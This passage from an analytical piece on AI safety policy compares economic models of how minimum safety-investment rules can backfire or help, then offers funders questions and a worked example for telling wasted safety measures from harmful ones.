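Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because the specialist won't make up the shortfall if the generalist doesn't. A required minimum safety level of 0.40 forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the generalist stops investing. The specialist does only what the law requires, so the final level of safety falls by a fifth.

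Laufer and colleagues prove that if the rule applies only to the specialist and both companies receive some revenue, there is always a minimum below the unregulated level that backfires in this way. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety. When the companies split revenue equally, the harmful range is 0.375 to 0.50, and it widens as the generalist's share grows. A minimum below that range has no effect.

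A law that sets suitable minimum safety investments for both companies raises safety and both companies' profits. Each would like the other to invest more but can't trust a promise to do so, and the law makes the promise binding. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Laufer's backfiring result may depend on how companies bargain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms and finds that minimum safety levels never reduce total investment in safety. In Laufer's model, the companies agree on shares before anyone invests, so a generalist that cuts its safety work keeps its share. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so it can charge more for a safer AI model. This difference in timing probably explains part of the disagreement, though Tsoy also assumes different costs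 and adds competition between the firms.

Even in Tsoy's model, a rule that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or stop firms from using AI. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In both models, companies invest in safety because it makes them money, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't their customers. The safest lesson for a regulator is to avoid setting a low minimum for specialists alone, since this can do harm in one model and achieves little in the other.

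### Telling a wasted measure from a harmful one

A wasted measure costs c and changes nothing else. A harmful one changes what people do, so a funder should look for the change:

- **Would the risky activity go ahead anyway?** If a developer would release the system with or without the measure, the measure can't cause the release. The more the developer is holding back, the larger h may be.
- **What will people stop doing once they have the measure?** The answer might be containment, a supplier's own safety work or a regulator's inspections. The measure has to do better than whatever it replaces.
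- **Does it reveal failures or hide them?** A test that exposes a fault while models are weak gives people time to respond. A patch that removes only the visible faults may delay the failure until models are stronger.
- **If the rest of the plan fails, will the disaster be larger or come sooner?** If neither, and the measure doesn't make a disaster more likely, h is zero and the funder risks only the money.
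- **Is the improvement large enough?** In the models of compensation, a small improvement can do harm where a much larger one would help.

A funder can sometimes reduce the harm while keeping the measure. Suppose the $5 million test has an h of $20 million because the company would drop containment after a good result. Paying another $1 million for a binding promise to keep containment might reduce h to $2 million. The break-even completion probability would then fall from 0.36 to 0.15, and at a q of 0.3 the test's expected net value would rise from -$4 million to $7.6 million.
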